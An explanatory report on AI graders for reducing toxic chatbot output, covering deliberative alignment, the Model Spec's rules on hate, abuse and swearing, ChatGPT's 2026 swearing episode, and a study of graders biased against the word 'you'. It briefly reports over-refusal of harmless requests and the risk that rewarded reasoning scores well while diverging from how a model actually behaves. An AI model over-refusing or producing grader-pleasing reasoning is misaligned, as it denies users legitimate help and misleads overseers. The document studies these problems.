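Mu, Helyar and colleagues report a combined score of 97.1 for a model trained with AI graders, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels. A model scores high only if it both avoids unsafe answers and answers harmless requests. The model trained on human labels was safe but refused too many harmless requests, so most of the gain came from less over-refusal. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI graders reduce toxic text, though it shows that they needn't increase over-refusal.

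The method works best when a policy can be split into simple statements that are easy to check, such as "The answer contains an apology". To decide whether a joke is affectionate or cruel, the grader has to use judgement much as a labeller would.

### Deliberative alignment

In both methods, the rules guide the grader, and the finished model learns only from rewritten examples and rewards. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI instead teach the text of the policy to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

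The researchers give a model a prompt together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A grader model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the researchers keep those that score well. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. The model has to recall the policy, including which part matters for a given request.

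Reinforcement learning follows. The grader again scores answers against the policy, but at this stage it is given only the answers, without the reasoning that led to them. Rewarding the reasoning too could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well but has little to do with how the model behaves.

No labeller writes or ranks answers for this safety training. OpenAI used the method on its o1 model, which scored 0.88 on StrongREJECT, a test of jailbreak resistance where higher scores are safer, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4o. The comparison exaggerates the method's effect, because o1 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o isn't. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues also report less over-refusal, so the safer scores aren't simply the result of refusing more requests of every kind.

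OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes deliberative alignment as helpful but incomplete. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. For instance, a model that has learned to cite a rule against abuse whenever it sees a slur might not apply the rule to a politely worded insult.

### Hate, abuse and swearing in the Model Spec

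The Model Spec is OpenAI's public account of the behaviour it wants from its models. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024, based partly on documents it already used internally (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The latest version, from 29 October 2026, centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

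These values often conflict, so a model also needs to know which instruction takes priority. OpenAI gives every rule, and every instruction from a business or a user, a level of authority. The three kinds of text treated separately here have different levels:

| Kind of text | Type of rule | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content aimed at protected groups | Hard rule | Nothing a business or user writes |
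| Insults and other abuse | Default | A clear request, such as asking for a roast |
| Swearing | Guideline | Context alone, such as a request to talk like a pirate |

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, places the rules on hateful content and abuse among the strictest. But OpenAI's March 2026 account gives the rule against abuse less authority. If a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally put that request above what OpenAI calls the "lower-authority policy against abuse".

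In its 2025 text on abuse, however, OpenAI wanted the model to joke at the expense of the user, or of others who would probably consent, but to refuse to abuse anyone who hadn't consented. A cruel poem about a colleague would break that rule, though InstructGPT's labellers would probably have ranked it above a refusal in training. OpenAI also wanted the model to stay neutral or disengage when a user kept insulting it.

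In OpenAI's scheme, the tone of a conversation or what the model knows about the user can override a guideline, but a user must ask explicitly to override a stronger default. Grok's instructions in July 2025 also made its tone depend on the thread it was answering. OpenAI's hard rule is meant to stop the model from producing hate speech in a hostile thread, even if the thread's tone has loosened the model's language.

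Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision kept this structure. But OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer, with a new default of following relevant social norms. It is unclear whether the swearing guideline survived. If OpenAI dropped it too, the model would have to work out from those norms whether swearing suits a conversation. This may make little practical difference, because guidelines already gave way to context.

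Anthropic has moved away from its 16 principles. Mowshowitz describes Claude's current constitution as focused on character and virtue, while OpenAI's document mostly sets out principles and rules for action. For toxic text, a rule such as "no slurs against protected groups" is easier to grade against, but a description of a considerate character may cover more insults that nobody thought to list.

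### A target for the model

Unlike the instructions that labellers used to receive, the Model Spec is written mainly for people to read and debate. OpenAI leaves out some internal policy distinctions and many details of training, so the public can't check exactly what text an AI grader receives when it scores an insult.

OpenAI's models also don't follow the Model Spec fully. OpenAI usually aims for the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and it acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI said when it released the October version that it was exploring new training methods to help models learn the five values.

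*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to track the gap. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. This is a sensible way to find a rule that models ignore completely, but a few examples per rule can't show how often a model breaks it, which is the important measure for rare events such as unprovoked abuse.

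### Why ChatGPT started swearing

In August 2026, users reported that ChatGPT had begun to swear without being asked. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a chat that Graham Barlow, an editor, had with it about an animated series. Barlow had written nothing stronger than "God damn" when ChatGPT used the f-word to emphasise how awful a character's actions were. Some of his colleagues and people in two Reddit threads had noticed the same change.

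Barlow suggested that the cause might be the Model Spec, which OpenAI had updated that week. The model was supposed to avoid swearing by default, but this was only a guideline that context could override. OpenAI's example was a user asking for a realistic pirate. Barlow had been criticising the characters with some passion, so ChatGPT may have matched the tone.

That is a good explanation of why the Model Spec permitted the swearing, but not of why the swearing began in August. The pirate example was already in the February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) and was still there in the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the update of 18 August 2026 as covering relationships with teenagers, false premises, the model's capabilities and limits, and some small edits, but don't mention swearing. Editing the Model Spec also doesn't change a model that is already in use, which has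 to learn the new rules in training.

A change of model is a more likely cause. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026), a Russian report, points out that the swearing coincided with free users' move to GPT-5.6 Luna. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and according to the report, OpenAI hadn't confirmed one.

OpenAI had also been adjusting the way ChatGPT talks all year. In January it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. In February it made the same model more "measured and grounded", and in May it tried to make GPT-5.5 Instant sound more natural in everyday conversation. None of these updates explicitly encouraged swearing, but rewarding a model for sounding natural could still do so, because people often swear in casual conversation.

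Reddit users quoted in Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* disagreed about whether ChatGPT was copying them. Some thought it had picked up their style. One ruled this out because they never swore at it, and thought ChatGPT was trying to sound more human. A handful of comments can't settle the question, and nobody has published a count of how often ChatGPT swore before and after August. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the change publicly.

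AI models sometimes swear outside of conversation. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing*, published in November, covers a report by the testing company Vals. The report's author, Connor Frank, found that models swear when they are stuck, "and mostly to themselves", which is different from cursing a cartoon villain to agree with a user.

### One sentence under several definitions

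InstructGPT's labellers would have counted ChatGPT's remark about the character as a fault, because their instructions listed crude language among the things a harmless answer avoids. A scorer such as Perspective would probably have rated it fairly toxic. Under the Model Spec, the same remark could be acceptable because of the conversation's tone. Barlow wasn't offended and preferred the new manner, but suspected that not everyone would.

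If ChatGPT swears more in friendly conversations, a study that uses a toxicity scorer will find that the model has become more toxic. OpenAI's own tests, which count only breaches of its policy, might show no change. Both results would be correct, but neither would show whether ChatGPT has become more hostile. That requires a measure of whether the model demeans or threatens anyone, and a curse about a fictional character's behaviour hardly does either.

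The change also means that a teacher who relied on the no-swearing default would have to ask explicitly for clean language, and might discover this only after ChatGPT had sworn in its response to a pupil's essay. OpenAI applies extra rules for users under 18, but a teacher's account might not trigger them.

### AI models that mistake "you" for an insult

A grader has to recognise toxic text no matter who writes the rules. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) compared AI models with human labellers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Most comments had at least four human labels, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its labellers called it toxic or very toxic. By that standard, 7.6 per cent were toxic.

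Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, was given the same question and definitions as the labellers and called 22 per cent of the comments toxic. At most about a third of the comments it flagged were toxic by the human standard.

Many of the mistakes had a common cause, which was the word "you". Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". The table shows how often it flagged comments that people considered non-toxic, compared with a single human labeller checked against the others:

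| Uses of "you" and similar words | Claude Haiku 5.5 | One human labeller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more | 51% | 10% |

All seven AI models that Yue tested had this bias. They may have learned it because insults often address someone directly, much as GPT-2 learned from the HH dataset to treat the names of some groups as warning signs.

A bias like this can reverse the conclusion of a study. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often than opening comments do. With each level of reply, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the human labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's, so a researcher who relied on Haiku would conclude that online arguments escalate. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two-thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered made the problem worse.

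Choosing the grader that agrees best with people doesn't solve this either, because an overall agreement figure doesn't show where the mistakes occur. On a sample of the comments, Haiku's ratings from 0 to 100 agreed with the human labels better than those of Gemma, an open model from Google (0.31 versus 0.26, where 0 is chance). Yet Haiku's ratings still showed toxicity rising in deeper replies, while Gemma's showed it falling, as the human labels did.

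Haiku also flagged "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. Chatbots constantly address their users as "you", so a grader with the same bias in those conversations would penalise ordinary helpful answers. Yue's evidence suggests that Haiku doesn't do this, but other graders might.

AI graders also err in both directions. Atil and colleagues found that AI judges rated chatbots' answers as less harmful than students did, whereas Yue's models rated news comments as more toxic than people did. A developer therefore can't correct for these errors by assuming that AI graders are always too strict or always too lenient.

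### When an AI model predicts people's views better than people do

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a more favourable account of AI judgement. They asked AI models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, rather than to judge the comment themselves. They took the correct answers from the ratings that at least 50 members of each group had given the 120 comments.

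For every group, one estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object, while some models overestimated it. One model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a few ratings are a poor guide to what a whole group thinks. Amin and colleagues break the average squared error of k labels into parts:

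error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

V is the variance of a single label around its average, and γ is the correlation between the labels' errors. Bias is a consistent tendency to be too high or too low. Adding labels shrinks only the last term.

Suppose 60 per cent of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If four women answer independently, their average estimates that share with a squared error of 0.06, or a typical error of about 24 percentage points. A model that is always 20 points too high has a squared error of 0.04, so it is more accurate than the four women's average. Six women would match the model and 50 would be far more accurate, but asking the same model 50 times would not reduce its 20-point bias.

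That makes AI estimates most useful when a developer can afford only one or two labels per answer, as in most of InstructGPT's training data. They are less useful when a developer can ask dozens of people, or when the group is small, seldom discussed online or defined by several characteristics at once. Amin and colleagues also think human participation remains essential when a decision's legitimacy depends on it.

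Reasoning before answering could make the models' estimates worse. Amin and colleagues found that the models drifted from predicting people's reactions towards applying a set of criteria. This drift would be an advantage for deliberative alignment, since the grader is supposed to apply a policy. But a careful AI grader may be a poor guide to whether an answer will offend anybody, so a developer has to check for offence and policy compliance separately.

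### What developers gain and lose

AI graders are more consistent than human labellers. When Yue had Haiku label about 60,000 comments a second time, 2.4 per cent of the labels changed. The people who rated prompts for PluriHarms were much less consistent in rating pairs of prompts with the same meaning, although the two measures aren't equivalent.

Consistent grading helps only if the judgements are right. Forty labellers' quirks partly cancel out, but a single grader applies the same quirks to every answer it scores. If it treats a harmless word as a sign of abuse, that error affects the reward for thousands of answers, and the chat model learns to avoid the word. Mu, Helyar and colleagues warn that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases. A developer who tests the finished model with a similar grader will probably miss the problem.

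Written rules are easier to criticise than the opinions of anonymous labellers, because outsiders can see when the rules change. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec, found that OpenAI had removed references to kindness and to loving humanity, and argued that these were never just matters of style. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The grader has to decide those cases, and its reasons may be as obscure to outsiders as a labeller's.

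The company still decides the rules. OpenAI invites public comments and says it has made many changes in response, but its own staff approve the final text. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way. InstructGPT's labellers also worked to a company's instructions, but they could bring their own experience to cases the instructions didn't cover. If a policy omits an insult that is common in Bangladesh, a Bangladeshi labeller might mark it down anyway, while an AI grader will do so only if it learned about the insult in training.

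The benefit to workers is easier to defend. When a model grades an abusive passage, workers like OpenAI's contractors in Kenya don't have to read it. People still see some abuse when they write prompts meant to provoke it and check the graders' work, but they see a few hundred examples rather than tens of thousands.

A small amount of human labelling can also catch a grader's mistakes. Yue proposes using the AI's scores to choose which comments people should label, then correcting the AI's results with those labels. In simulated tests on a collection of more than a million comments, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false finding that toxicity rises in deeper replies.
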